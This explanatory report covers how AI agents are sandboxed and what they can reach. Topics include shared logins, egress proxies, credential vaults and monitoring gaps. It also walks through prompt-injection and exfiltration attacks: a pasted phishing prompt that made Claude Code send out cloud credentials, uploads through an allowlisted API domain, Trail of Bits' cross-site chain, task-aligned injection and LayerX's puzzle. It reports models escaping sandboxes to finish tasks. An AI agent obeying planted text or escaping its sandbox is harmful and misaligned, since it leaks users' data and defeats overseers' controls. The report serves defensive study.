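Grok Bot lets a user create several agents, called Bots, each with its own role and conversation. All the Bots on one account use the same cloud computer. They share browser cookies, files and command-line credentials, so that one can continue work that another has saved (xAI's *Use the computer and apps*). Only their screens are separate. xAI tells users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary.

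Suppose the bookkeeper has one Bot that collects invoices from supplier portals and another that summarises posts people send her on X. She has never asked the second Bot to open a portal, but it runs on a computer that is signed in to all five, so an attacker who hijacks it with a hostile post could use those logins. Splitting the work between two Bots keeps her conversations tidier but doesn't reduce the damage an attacker could do.

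xAI does separate one user from another. Each gets a dedicated virtual machine, and one user can't reach another's, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot security FAQ*. Cursor, whose accounts people use to sign in to Grok Bot, advises anyone whose workload needs its own credentials to create a separate Cursor user for it. The bookkeeper could get real separation this way, but she would need a second account to get it.

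The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that OpenAI instead gives each Dot its own virtual machine and browser. A logged-in session in one Dot's browser should therefore be unavailable to another Dot. This separation would not help if the user signed both Dots in to the same mailbox or gave both the same connected app.

Teams can share a login as well as a machine. In Devin, one person can sign in to a site through the cloud browser and save the logged-in state to a setup the whole organisation uses. Colleagues' new sessions then start logged in, so they don't each have to sign in to a test site. But if the login is a personal one, the site will attribute colleagues' actions to the person who signed in, and any teammate's session, if hijacked, can use that person's access.

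A team can share a Grok Bot without sharing one person's sessions. According to Cursor, a teammate's Bot usually works on the computer of whoever is talking to it, so it uses that person's logins. Someone who adds a copy of another user's Bot gets its configuration but not the owner's computer or logins.

### Taking access back

Ending an agent's access can take more than one step. Anthropic tells administrators that turning off cookie import in Cowork stops new imports, but cookies already imported remain until users clear their browsing data or the cookies expire. Deleting a Grok Bot removes its profile, conversation and routines, but its logins and files may remain on the computer that the other Bots still use.

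Claude Duet uses the same app connections as the rest of Claude, so disconnecting an app cuts off new access for both. But any information from the app that Duet has already saved to its memory stays there until the user resets that memory (Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026)).

Clearing a cookie from the agent's browser deletes only that copy, and the site's server may still accept any others. Logging out on the site usually ends the session on the server, and many services also let a user sign out of all her devices at once. Access is simpler to revoke with an extension, because it uses the browser's own cookies and creates no copy. If the user removes the extension, the agent loses access to all her sessions and she stays signed in.

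### From the cloud to the laptop and back

OpenAI released Operator, its first agent that could use a browser, on 23 January 2025. Operator ran in a remote browser and asked the user to take control to enter passwords or payment details. The user could log it out of every site with one click. OpenAI trained Operator to decline banking transactions and required the user to supervise it closely on email and financial sites (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which also worked on its own virtual computer.

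Developers then began putting agents on the user's own computer, where the user was already logged in. Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, and OpenAI released Atlas for macOS that October. *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the closure of Atlas in July 2026, set 9 August as its last day, and moved its features into the ChatGPT desktop app and browser extension. Google had already closed Project Mariner, its experimental browser agent, in May and moved the technology into other products, including Chrome.

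These closures suggest that two large companies found it easier to bring an agent to software people already had than to persuade them to change browsers. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* goes too far in treating the closures as complete disproof of the idea of a dedicated browser for agents, since Perplexity's Comet was still available on every major platform at the time and Atlas had only ever run on Macs.

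By autumn 2026, the main new products were personal agents on cloud machines. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September, three weeks after Meta launched Muse, and Anthropic previewed Claude Duet in October. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express. All three agents keep working after the user puts their phone away. An agent on a laptop stops when the laptop goes to sleep, which probably explains much of the move back to the cloud.

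The new machines hold far more than a temporary container does. Each Muse user gets a dedicated virtual machine that stores the data and credentials for every service they connect (Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026)). Duet checks connected accounts every few hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) writes that Meta's staff gave early versions of Muse access to their inboxes and calendars and the ability to run commands, then left them to work unattended, "which didn’t always work out as planned".

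Users may also see less of the work than they did with Operator. In Duet's preview version, users can't watch the agent's browser or take it over (Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent manages work across thousands of connected apps*). They can follow a task list, and Duet asks them to approve some actions, such as payments. Operator's designers wanted users to watch while it was in their mailboxes, whereas a background agent is useful largely because users don't have to watch it.

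### The laptop and the mailbox

A cloud browser, like a container, doesn't stop a signed-in agent from misusing an account. Suppose the bookkeeper signs an agent in to the firm's webmail in a cloud browser, and a hidden instruction in a message hijacks the agent. The attacker can't read the files on her laptop, install anything there or use the other accounts open in her Chrome. But the attacker may be able to make the agent forward payroll records from her mail, even while the laptop is off.

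A cloud browser signed in to the user's mail protects her laptop but not her mailbox. It can also protect accounts she hasn't signed it in to, although an attacker who can read her mail may be able to reset the passwords for some of them.

*Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* ranks local arrangements as the most secure because the user's credentials never leave her computer. That is a good argument when the danger is a break-in at the provider, which may hold sessions for many customers, but it is much weaker when the danger is a hijacked agent. An extension agent keeps every cookie on the laptop but can still use all of them, while an agent in a cloud browser can use only the sessions the user has opened there.

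To protect the mailbox itself, the user has to limit what the agent may do in it. A reporter who used Muse for a week gave it read-only access to a personal Gmail account, so it could read messages but not delete or send them (Mint's *I tried Meta’s Muse AI agent*). Muse still found a forgotten dentist's bill. A hijacked agent with that permission could not have forwarded mail from the account, but it could have read all of it and might have sent it out another way, such as through a form on a web page.

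## What does a sandbox protect, and what still gets out?

Engineers can also limit how a hijacked agent might send data out. A sandbox does this for the programs the agent runs, and it can restrict which files, system calls and credentials those programs can use.

### Files, system calls, network and credentials

Suppose the bookkeeper gives an agent a folder of supplier invoices, and the agent writes a short script to add up the tax. One invoice contains a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it by adding code that searches the rest of her laptop for passwords. Without a sandbox, the script runs with all the access she has.

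A sandbox can limit which files the script can access. The software mounts the invoice folder, making it visible inside the sandbox, and leaves out the rest of the disk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, lists three ways to mount a folder in Cowork: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. Read-only access is enough for a script that adds up tax.

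The sandbox can also limit a script's system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program needs them to open a file or a network connection. A filter can reject calls that an ordinary script never needs, such as one to restart the machine. The default filter in Docker, a popular system for running containers, blocks about 44 system calls, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

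The strictest sandboxes have no network connection. If a task needs one, the sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, a relay program that checks each destination against an allowlist of approved hosts. Limiting where a program can send data is called egress control. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, the proxy is a command's only route to the network, so a program that ignores it can't connect (Anthropic gives database clients as an example).

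Whoever sets up the sandbox also has to decide which credentials it contains. Programs often read passwords and keys from files or environment variables (settings that one program passes to another). Even a read-only copy of a software project may include database passwords, so Anthropic suggests copying in only the files the task needs.

The operating system enforces the sandbox's file and network limits while a program runs and applies them to any other program it starts, so the limits don't depend on anyone noticing an attack. A permission check is based on the text of a command before it runs, and can be wrong about what the command will do.

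A sandbox that restricts only file access or only network access gives weak protection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's SSH keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

### Process sandboxes, gVisor and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how directly a program can reach the computer's own kernel. A flaw in the kernel may let a program past every limit the kernel enforces, so stronger sandboxes put another layer between the two. The ratings of slowdown and effort below come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

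| Type | What it isolates | Kernel | Slowdown | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | One program and whatever it starts, limited to chosen files and hosts | The computer's own | Very low | Low |
| Ordinary container | A group of programs with their own view of files, processes and network | The computer's own | Low | Medium |
| gVisor container | The same, with most system calls intercepted | gVisor's substitute for most calls | Medium to high | Medium |
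| Virtual machine | A whole operating system | Its own | High | Medium to high |

Seatbelt comes with macOS, and bubblewrap is a Linux tool. Both add little overhead because they restrict a program where it already runs instead of starting a second system. An ordinary container also relies on the computer's own kernel, and the University of Cambridge notes in its guidance on agent sandboxes that programs have escaped from containers in practice through kernel flaws.

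gVisor answers most of a container's system calls itself, so malicious code would have to defeat gVisor before it could attack the real kernel. The price depends on the work. Pure calculation runs at about full speed because it makes few system calls. Simple system calls take about twice as long, and a program that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs under a hypervisor, software that shares out the physical hardware. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because the hypervisor and the devices it emulates may have flaws. Startup time and memory use also vary a good deal. Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, can start one in under an eighth of a second with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

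A full virtual machine uses more of a laptop's resources than a simpler sandbox does. Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg, quoted in Willison's *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026), said Cowork's users disliked how its local virtual machine used disk space, drained the battery and slowed performance. Moving Cowork to the cloud kept the barrier, but Anthropic now has to supply the resources to run it.

None of these barriers is perfect. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. In July 2026, researchers found that Cowork could read credentials on a Mac after escaping its local virtual machine, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. A stronger barrier makes such escapes harder, but it doesn't stop data from leaving by an approved route.

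### How Anthropic contains three products

Anthropic's May 2026 account compares three of its products and describes what went wrong with them. The company gave each product a different sandbox, based partly on how well the typical user could judge what the agent was about to do.

In an ordinary chat, Claude's code runs in a container that uses gVisor. That code can't reach the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concern was to protect its own systems and keep customers' data separate from each other. Much of the work before launch was therefore conventional, such as configuring networks and setting up how internal services identify each other.

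Claude Code usually runs on a developer's own machine, where it needs access to the project's files and the ability to run commands. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic expected developers to understand these requests, but within weeks users were approving them with little attention.

Anthropic then added a process sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside it can change files in the project folder but have no network access by default, and most of them no longer need approval. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use in 2025. That figure does not directly measure how many attacks the sandbox stops. Fewer prompts make users safer only if the sandbox's limits are tight enough to replace the decisions they no longer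 make.

Those limits have some large gaps in the current version. The sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If it can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, although an administrator can forbid this. The sandbox covers only shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and connectors that run on the user's computer have the same access as the user. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that this sandbox alone isn't enough for an agent that works unattended, and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a wider process sandbox.

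In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside a local virtual machine. It could access only the folder the user chose and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's keychain, the operating system's password store. This version also had no program outside the sandbox that could grant exceptions. Claude Code has one, and a persuasive injected instruction or a careless click might lead it to grant an exception.

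Under that design, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and now only runs code inside it. The company says the effect on security is minimal because the virtual machine still limits what that code can do.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that in local sessions, file reads and writes and web fetches now run directly on the user's device, where a permission system in the app controls them and the hypervisor no longer does. Anthropic built this permission system itself, and the main lesson it drew from its failures is to distrust the parts a company builds itself.

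### The employee who pasted an attacker's prompt

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff by emailing an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told Claude to read a file of credentials for Amazon's cloud service and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When the team repeated it 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

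The figure measures how reliably this one prompt worked, not how often phishing prompts work in general, since Anthropic tested only one. But the reason it worked applies widely. Prompt injection usually arrives in a web page or a file, and the model's defences are designed to detect text that conflicts with what the user wants. Here the user had typed or pasted the instruction herself, so there was no conflict to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

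Anthropic concludes that only limits on Claude's environment could have prevented the theft. Restricting file access would have kept the credentials out of Claude's reach, and restricting outbound network traffic would have blocked the transmission, no matter who requested it.

But a sandbox with loose settings might not have helped. By default, commands in Claude Code's current sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user lists the ones to protect. Commands need approval to contact a new host, but this comes from the user or, in one mode, from a second model that reviews the command. An employee who has just pasted a prompt at a colleague's request may well approve the host too. A stricter setting blocks every host that isn't on the allowlist without asking, which is much closer to the control the test showed was needed.

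After the test, the team posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a marker to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Data that left through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved domains. One was the domain for Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security firm PromptArmor showed that access to that domain was enough to leak a user's files.

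In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and gives Claude a file with hidden instructions. Claude follows them and uploads a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress proxy allows the upload because the destination is on its allowlist, and Cowork never asks the user for approval. PromptArmor used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a different test with the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records. The firm says that researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

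The virtual machine worked as its designers intended, but they had mistakenly treated the allowlist as a list of safe places. Approving a domain grants access to every function it offers. Anthropic's interface lets any customer upload files to an account, so approving it for Cowork also allowed uploads to a stranger's account.

Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that reads requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those with the session token issued to that machine. A request with an attacker's key now fails. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look the same as those from any other customer's program once they reach Anthropic's servers.

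This works for Anthropic's interface because the company issues the tokens and so knows which one to expect. It is harder to do for other domains. Suppose the bookkeeper's employer lets an agent reach the cloud storage service where the firm keeps its records. Anyone can open an account at the same domain, so a proxy that checks only the domain would also let the agent reach an attacker's storage. Anthropic's documentation gives a similar warning about github.com.

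A proxy could inspect each request to see which account it concerns, but most web traffic is encrypted. The proxy would have to decrypt the traffic, check it and encrypt it again, and programs in the sandbox would have to trust the proxy's certificate. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't do this by default. It allows or blocks connections based on the host name that the program supplies, and Anthropic says that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its real destination.

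Some products don't limit outbound connections by default. Pluto Security tested Managed Agents, which runs developers' Claude agents on Anthropic's servers, and found the network controls well made, but the default setting allowed access to the whole internet. Even with an allowlist, the sandbox could reach some Anthropic systems that weren't on it. Cowork's cloud sessions start with no network access for large organisations. This is safer, but an administrator who approves a few broad domains brings back much of the same risk.

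### Keeping credentials outside

The phishing attack in the test would have failed if the credentials had been kept outside the sandbox, because a program can't steal a credential from a sandbox that never contained it, even if an attacker has fooled the agent. Many newer designs therefore keep credentials outside the sandbox and let the agent use them without giving it a copy.

In the simplest version, the agent sends a request with no credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks the request, adds the credential and forwards it. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs in the cloud, the real GitHub token stays encrypted on Anthropic's servers. The virtual machine gets a substitute that works only for that session, so a stolen copy would soon expire. When Claude uploads a code change, a proxy verifies the substitute and attaches the real token before sending the change to GitHub.

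The proxy also rejects attempts to delete a branch, a separate line of work on the code. When Anthropic launched the service in October 2025, it said the proxy could ensure that Claude pushed only to the branch set up for the task. According to its current documentation, GitHub controls which branches Claude can push to, using whatever rules the repository's owner has set. If the owner has set none, the proxy may not protect the main branch.

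Cowork's cloud sessions keep the connector tokens that open the user's mail or calendar outside the sandbox. The only tokens inside are for the session, and they expire within hours. When Claude needs a message, Anthropic's servers request it from the mail service and return the result. Password managers and sign-in forms can do something similar for passwords.

Anthropic moved Claude's credentials into a vault outside the sandbox, and Pluto Security's tests confirmed that the credentials never enter the sandbox. The company's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why it made the change. In the early design, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then have used the stolen tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Narrower tokens would have limited what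 a thief could do, but Anthropic would have had to guess what Claude couldn't do with them, and that guess gets riskier as models improve.

On a developer's own machine, Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real key. The proxy swaps in the real key only when the request goes to an approved host. To set this up, the developer has to list each credential and let the proxy decrypt traffic. Placeholders for whole credential files work on Linux but not on a Mac, where Claude Code blocks access to the file instead. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a similar store of "network secrets" that cloud sessions can use but not read.

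### Harm through authorised calls

Keeping a credential out of the sandbox stops an attacker from stealing it and using it elsewhere, but a hijacked agent can still use it. If the bookkeeper connects an agent to the accounting system, Anthropic's servers hold the token outside the sandbox and make each call for the agent. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's bank details. The agent requests the change, the server attaches a valid token, and the firm's next payment to that supplier goes to the attacker.

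This is Hardy's confused deputy problem again, except that the proxy holds the credentials instead of the agent. The proxy can match a credential to a request, but it can't determine whether the user or text in an invoice prompted the request. *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any setup with network access can leak what the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can damage it.

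A token that let the agent draft bills but not change bank details would have stopped this attack. Anthropic likewise says that a company can give agents read-only access to databases much more freely than the power to change live data. The proxy could also block certain operations, as the GitHub proxy does, but someone has to know in advance which ones are dangerous. If the bookkeeper's job includes updating suppliers' bank details, a rule against all such changes would also block her legitimate ones.

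### What the company's security team can no longer see

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It monitors running programs for signs of an attack, such as a word processor reading password files. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, security teams at those businesses asked why their EDR software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing.

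This happened because the virtual machine's barrier, which keeps the agent's code away from the rest of the computer, also keeps monitoring software from inspecting that code. All of Cowork's work inside the virtual machine looks to the EDR software like one opaque program. Moving Cowork to the cloud didn't fix this, because the work then happens on Anthropic's computers, where the customer's monitoring software isn't installed. Anthropic tells businesses that must monitor endpoints for compliance to consider this before adopting Cowork.

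An advantage of a process sandbox is that monitoring software on the developer's computer should be able to detect Claude Code's commands, because they run there as ordinary programs. A company may therefore have to choose between stronger isolation and better monitoring of what the agent does.

Anthropic offers records as a partial substitute. Administrators can export logs of Cowork's activity in a standard format called OpenTelemetry and retrieve session records through a separate compliance interface. In May, Anthropic conceded that fetching logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. An investigator could use the records to reconstruct what an agent did, but the files may already be gone by then.

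Even a complete, up-to-date log may not reveal an attack. If an injected instruction makes an agent send data through an approved service, the log shows a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what a tool returns before Claude reads it, although this slows the agent down and misses some attacks. In the bookkeeper's case, the accounting system would record a change of bank details under her name. An investigator would also need a record of what the agent had read beforehand to find out that an invoice had caused the change.

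## What can a hostile web page do to an agent that is logged in?

Hostile text can reach an agent through an invoice, or through the reviews, comments, advertisements and direct messages that strangers write on the web. A browser agent may read these while the user's accounts are open. The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, keeps a hostile page's scripts away from those accounts, but it offers much less protection when an agent reads the hostile page and then acts on another site.

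### Why the same-origin policy doesn't bind an agent

Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent in her own browser to compare packaging wholesalers, and one wholesaler's page contains a planted instruction to copy her latest email into its enquiry form. The agent reads the page and opens her webmail, and the browser attaches her cookie as usual. The agent then copies the email into the form. The browser allows each step because she could have taken it herself. It doesn't check whether text from the wholesaler's page caused the agent to open her mail.

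That leaves the model's judgement as the only barrier between the two sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy in such a browser is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Chrome runs different sites in separate processes to keep them apart, and Google says that an attacker who takes over an unrestricted agent has in effect bypassed that isolation.

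People also carry information between tabs, and criminals trick them too. Kohlbrenner, quoted by the University of Washington, says these are to some extent the attacks one would use against a human, adapted for machines, but that agents still fall for some that people would not. For example, few people would paste their email into a wholesaler's form because a line on the page told them to.

### Four trust zones

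Trail of Bits divides a browser with a built-in agent into four trust zones, which should not exchange data freely. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent loop on the user's computer. Third-party servers run the model, so data sent there leaves the user's control. The browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each a separate zone. The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and files.

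Every tool the agent has moves data between these zones. The firm sorts the risky movements into four kinds of violation.

| Violation | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat | The agent reads a stranger's page or PDF |
| CTX_IN (context in) | From the user's sites into the chat | The agent reads a page in her account |
| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | From the chat into the user's sites or browser records | The agent logs her in somewhere or adds to her browsing history |
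| CTX_OUT (context out) | From the chat to the external network | The agent opens a web address that contains her data |

A useful agent does most of these things every day, so the danger comes mainly from combining them. Using INJECTION alone, Trail of Bits made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. When REV_CTX_IN was added, a hostile page could silently log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where she might enter private information, thinking the account was hers.

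One data theft involved three of the four violations. The user was logged in to an ordinary web service and asked the agent to summarise a page written by a stranger.

1. The agent loaded the page, which brought the attacker's text into the chat (INJECTION).
2. Following that text, the agent opened a page of the web service. The browser attached the user's cookie, so the service returned her own page, and her name entered the chat (CTX_IN). The model's provider received it as well.
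3. The agent built a web address that contained the name and opened it (CTX_OUT).

An attacker could also use an address under someone else's domain. Trail of Bits used a made-up address under Wikipedia's domain. To open it, the browser had to look it up in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, and anyone able to watch unencrypted lookups could read the name. Approving only reputable domains would not have stopped this.

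### Cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery

Trail of Bits compares its attacks to cross-site scripting (XSS) and cross-site request forgery (CSRF), which web developers have fought for decades. In XSS, an attacker gets a script into a page on a trusted site, for instance by posting a comment that the site displays without removing the code. The browser treats the script as the site's own, so the same-origin policy gives it access to the user's data there. In CSRF, the attack that Barth traced to ambient authority, a hostile page makes the browser send another site a request with the user's cookie.

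Prompt injection resembles XSS because text that should only be content acts as an instruction. The closest parallel is an attack through Instagram, in which testers sent the user a direct message containing hidden instructions. When she asked the agent to summarise her messages, it followed those instructions and leaked contact names or parts of her conversations. As with a script stored in a comment, the hostile text stayed on a trusted site until the victim opened it. Perfect separation between sites would not fully prevent this, because the hostile message and the private ones are on the same site, and an agent that can type there could send the data out through Instagram's own chat.

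The theft of the user's name was closer to CSRF, since the browser added her cookie to a request that an outsider had designed. It was worse than ordinary CSRF in one respect, because the agent reads the reply to the forged request, which a hostile page can't read, and can pass it on.

The usual defence against CSRF, a secret value in the site's genuine form, doesn't work here either. As Hossen points out, an agent opens the genuine form and submits it, so its request looks just like the user's.

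Trail of Bits tested several products but gives no success rates and doesn't name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. The attacks are good evidence about the design of these browsers, but they can't help a reader choose one.

### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran the same tests on seven products: Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They tested Atlas with and without its agent mode, which let it act on pages.

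The questions fell into three groups. The first was about what the agent reads, such as pages embedded in other pages, other open tabs, hidden text and pages that look different to a signed-in user. The second was about whether the agent reads what the user has typed, acts on a page or runs its own code there. The third was about whether it carries information from one site to another in its memory.

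To answer these questions, the researchers built test pages on two domains about a person named Alice. They wrote that Alice liked cats on the outer page, and that she liked horses on a page embedded in it from the other domain. If an agent included horses when asked which animals Alice likes, it had read the embedded page. The researchers needed only one success to record that an agent did something. If the agent didn't do it, they tried at least three times, each in a new chat.

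| Product | Reads embedded pages from another origin | Reads tabs from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks | Reads a masked password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | After permission to switch mode | No |
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in its logged-in setting |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, with Auto Browse | No |
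| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Atlas in agent mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet all read embedded pages from other origins. The rest read no embedded pages, even from the same origin, which is stricter than the same-origin policy requires. Edge read none, but it was the only product that freely read several tabs from different sites. Every product read pages as they appear to the signed-in user.

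Claude in Chrome was also the only agent that ran its own JavaScript in pages, including pages embedded in other pages. It could do this because it is an extension with permission to access every site, while the browsers' own makers built the other agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider running JavaScript the most dangerous ability an agent could have, because an attacker who controlled the agent could run any code in any site's pages.

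### The attack on Atlas

The researchers demonstrated a data theft from start to finish against Atlas in agent mode. The user visited a hostile page, which had another site's page embedded in it, and asked Atlas for a summary. Atlas followed instructions in the hostile page's text to include the embedded page in its summary and type the summary into a form, which automatically sent it to the attacker.

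The theft also worked in the other direction, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it. This is more worrying because advertisements routinely appear inside other pages. The University of Washington compares the danger to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's messages. An attacker who embeds a sensitive site in their own page may find little worth stealing, because many such sites refuse to be embedded and browsers restrict the cookies they send to embedded pages.

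Gemini, Claude and Comet had the abilities this attack needs, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't find an injection that worked on them. In a separate test, the user told each agent to do whatever the page instructed. Atlas in agent mode obeyed, while Gemini, Claude and Comet refused. The researchers caution that their attempts were deliberately simple and that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

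The same abilities would let one site act on another as well as read it. In one demonstration, instructions in an embedded page led Claude to change the text of the surrounding page. Claude did this only after the user had confirmed the action, so the demonstration shows that the agent was technically able to make the change, but not that an attacker could get past its defences.

The third danger was that an agent could remember false claims from pages the user had visited. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list animals from many of the Alice pages that the user had visited at different times. If one of those pages had been false, Comet might have included its claim in the list. Roesner and Kohlbrenner imagine a user who visits a fake bank site with a false phone number and later asks the agent for her bank's number. The agent may no longer be able to identify where the number came from.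 For this attack to work, the agent only has to read the page and remember it, without any prompt injection. A July 2026 study listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab found that instructions planted in agents' memory files could be used to attack later sessions as well as the current one.

### What the Washington study couldn't determine

The tests recorded what each agent did, which may be less than it could do. An agent may leave out an embedded page because the browser never supplies it, or because the developer trained the model not to use it. A better injection might overcome that training, but it couldn't make the browser supply the missing text.

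The evidence is clearest for Firefox, because the researchers could see the prompt it sends to the model when the user clicks a button to summarise the page. That prompt contained the outer page's text and nothing about embedded pages. With Copilot they could see only its answers, which suggested that it had no information that the embedded pages existed. Atlas in ordinary mode sometimes included embedded text in early trials but later stopped, so its failure to include that text may have come from the model.

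The results also depend on the settings. The researchers let Claude act without asking for approval each time and let Atlas use the user's logins. Users can choose these settings, but a more cautious user would have had more protection. The study also gives no success rates, because it recorded only whether an attack worked at least once.

The companies had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper came out, but the University of Washington later reported that the company had declined it too. Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

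OpenAI's objection has some force, because the researchers used a simplified injection on their own site. But the data reached the attacker's server, and OpenAI could have fixed the access to embedded pages without waiting for a more realistic attack. Microsoft partly funded the work through gifts, which the researchers disclosed. Its Edge browser was among the more restricted products, but the researchers also reported that it had free access to other tabs.

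In the paper, they advised users to avoid these browsers for now. On the project's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead recommend caution, particularly with Claude in Chrome.

### Which products have changed

The full attack worked only on Atlas, which no longer exists. The Washington results don't show whether the desktop app and Chrome extension that took over its features separate sites better than Atlas did.

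Gemini couldn't type into pages until Google introduced Auto Browse in late January, during the study, so a result from a few weeks earlier would have made it look safer. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that Claude in Chrome left beta in late August and became available on all paid plans, with built-in defences against injection.

Comet, Claude in Chrome, and Chrome's and Edge's own agents were all still in use in September, when researchers attacked them through malicious extensions (Ofonagoro, 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*). People use such browsers for sensitive accounts. One of the users who sued Perplexity over tracking in late November said he had banked online in Comet, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*.

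### Instructions that look like help

Attackers had better methods than the blunt instructions in the Washington tests. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) described one they called task-aligned injection. The attacker's text appears to help with the user's task instead of telling the agent to ignore her. For example, a comment might claim that the page is out of date and that the agent must visit a newer version elsewhere to write a complete summary.

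The researchers tried this on four agents. Do Browser ran as an extension in the user's browser, Browser Use opened a fresh browser on the user's computer, and OpenOperator ran remotely. OpenAI's Operator also ran remotely but could keep the user's logins. They built a travel website, posted hostile comments on it, and gave the agents ordinary jobs such as summarising a page.

Researchers identified nine kinds of harm. Four threatened every agent, even one that was not logged in: stopping the task early, trapping the agent in a loop, sending it to another site and making it give a false answer. Reading private data, taking over credentials and acting in the user's name required a logged-in session or stored credentials. The others involved the user's camera or local files. In one test, Do Browser used a test Twitter account to post a confession of theft.

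Attacks on Browser Use succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials when it ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 trials for each combination of harm and model. Those models are now old, and the researchers sometimes reworded an attack to suit the model, so these rates are not estimates of how often such attacks succeed today.

Operator's behaviour may be more relevant today. It usually asked before posting a comment, but posted without asking when the user had said she was leaving and wanted the whole job done. It also raised fewer warnings when the hostile text was worded as recommendations than when it was worded as orders.

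### LayerX's puzzle

A hostile page can also mislead an agent by convincing it that its actions have no real consequences. LayerX, a browser security company, tested this attack on six products: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude's Chrome extension. It named the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero has been conditioned to obey. *BioShocking AI* (Underhill, 2026) covered the work on 29 June.

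The user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, so the agent learned that ordinary rules didn't apply in the game. A later step sent the agent to an address that redirected to the user's work repository on GitHub, where she was signed in. The agent copied login credentials from a file there and handed them over as part of the game. LayerX reports that all six agents failed to recognise that they should refuse to do this.

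| Product | Date LayerX reported it | Status according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
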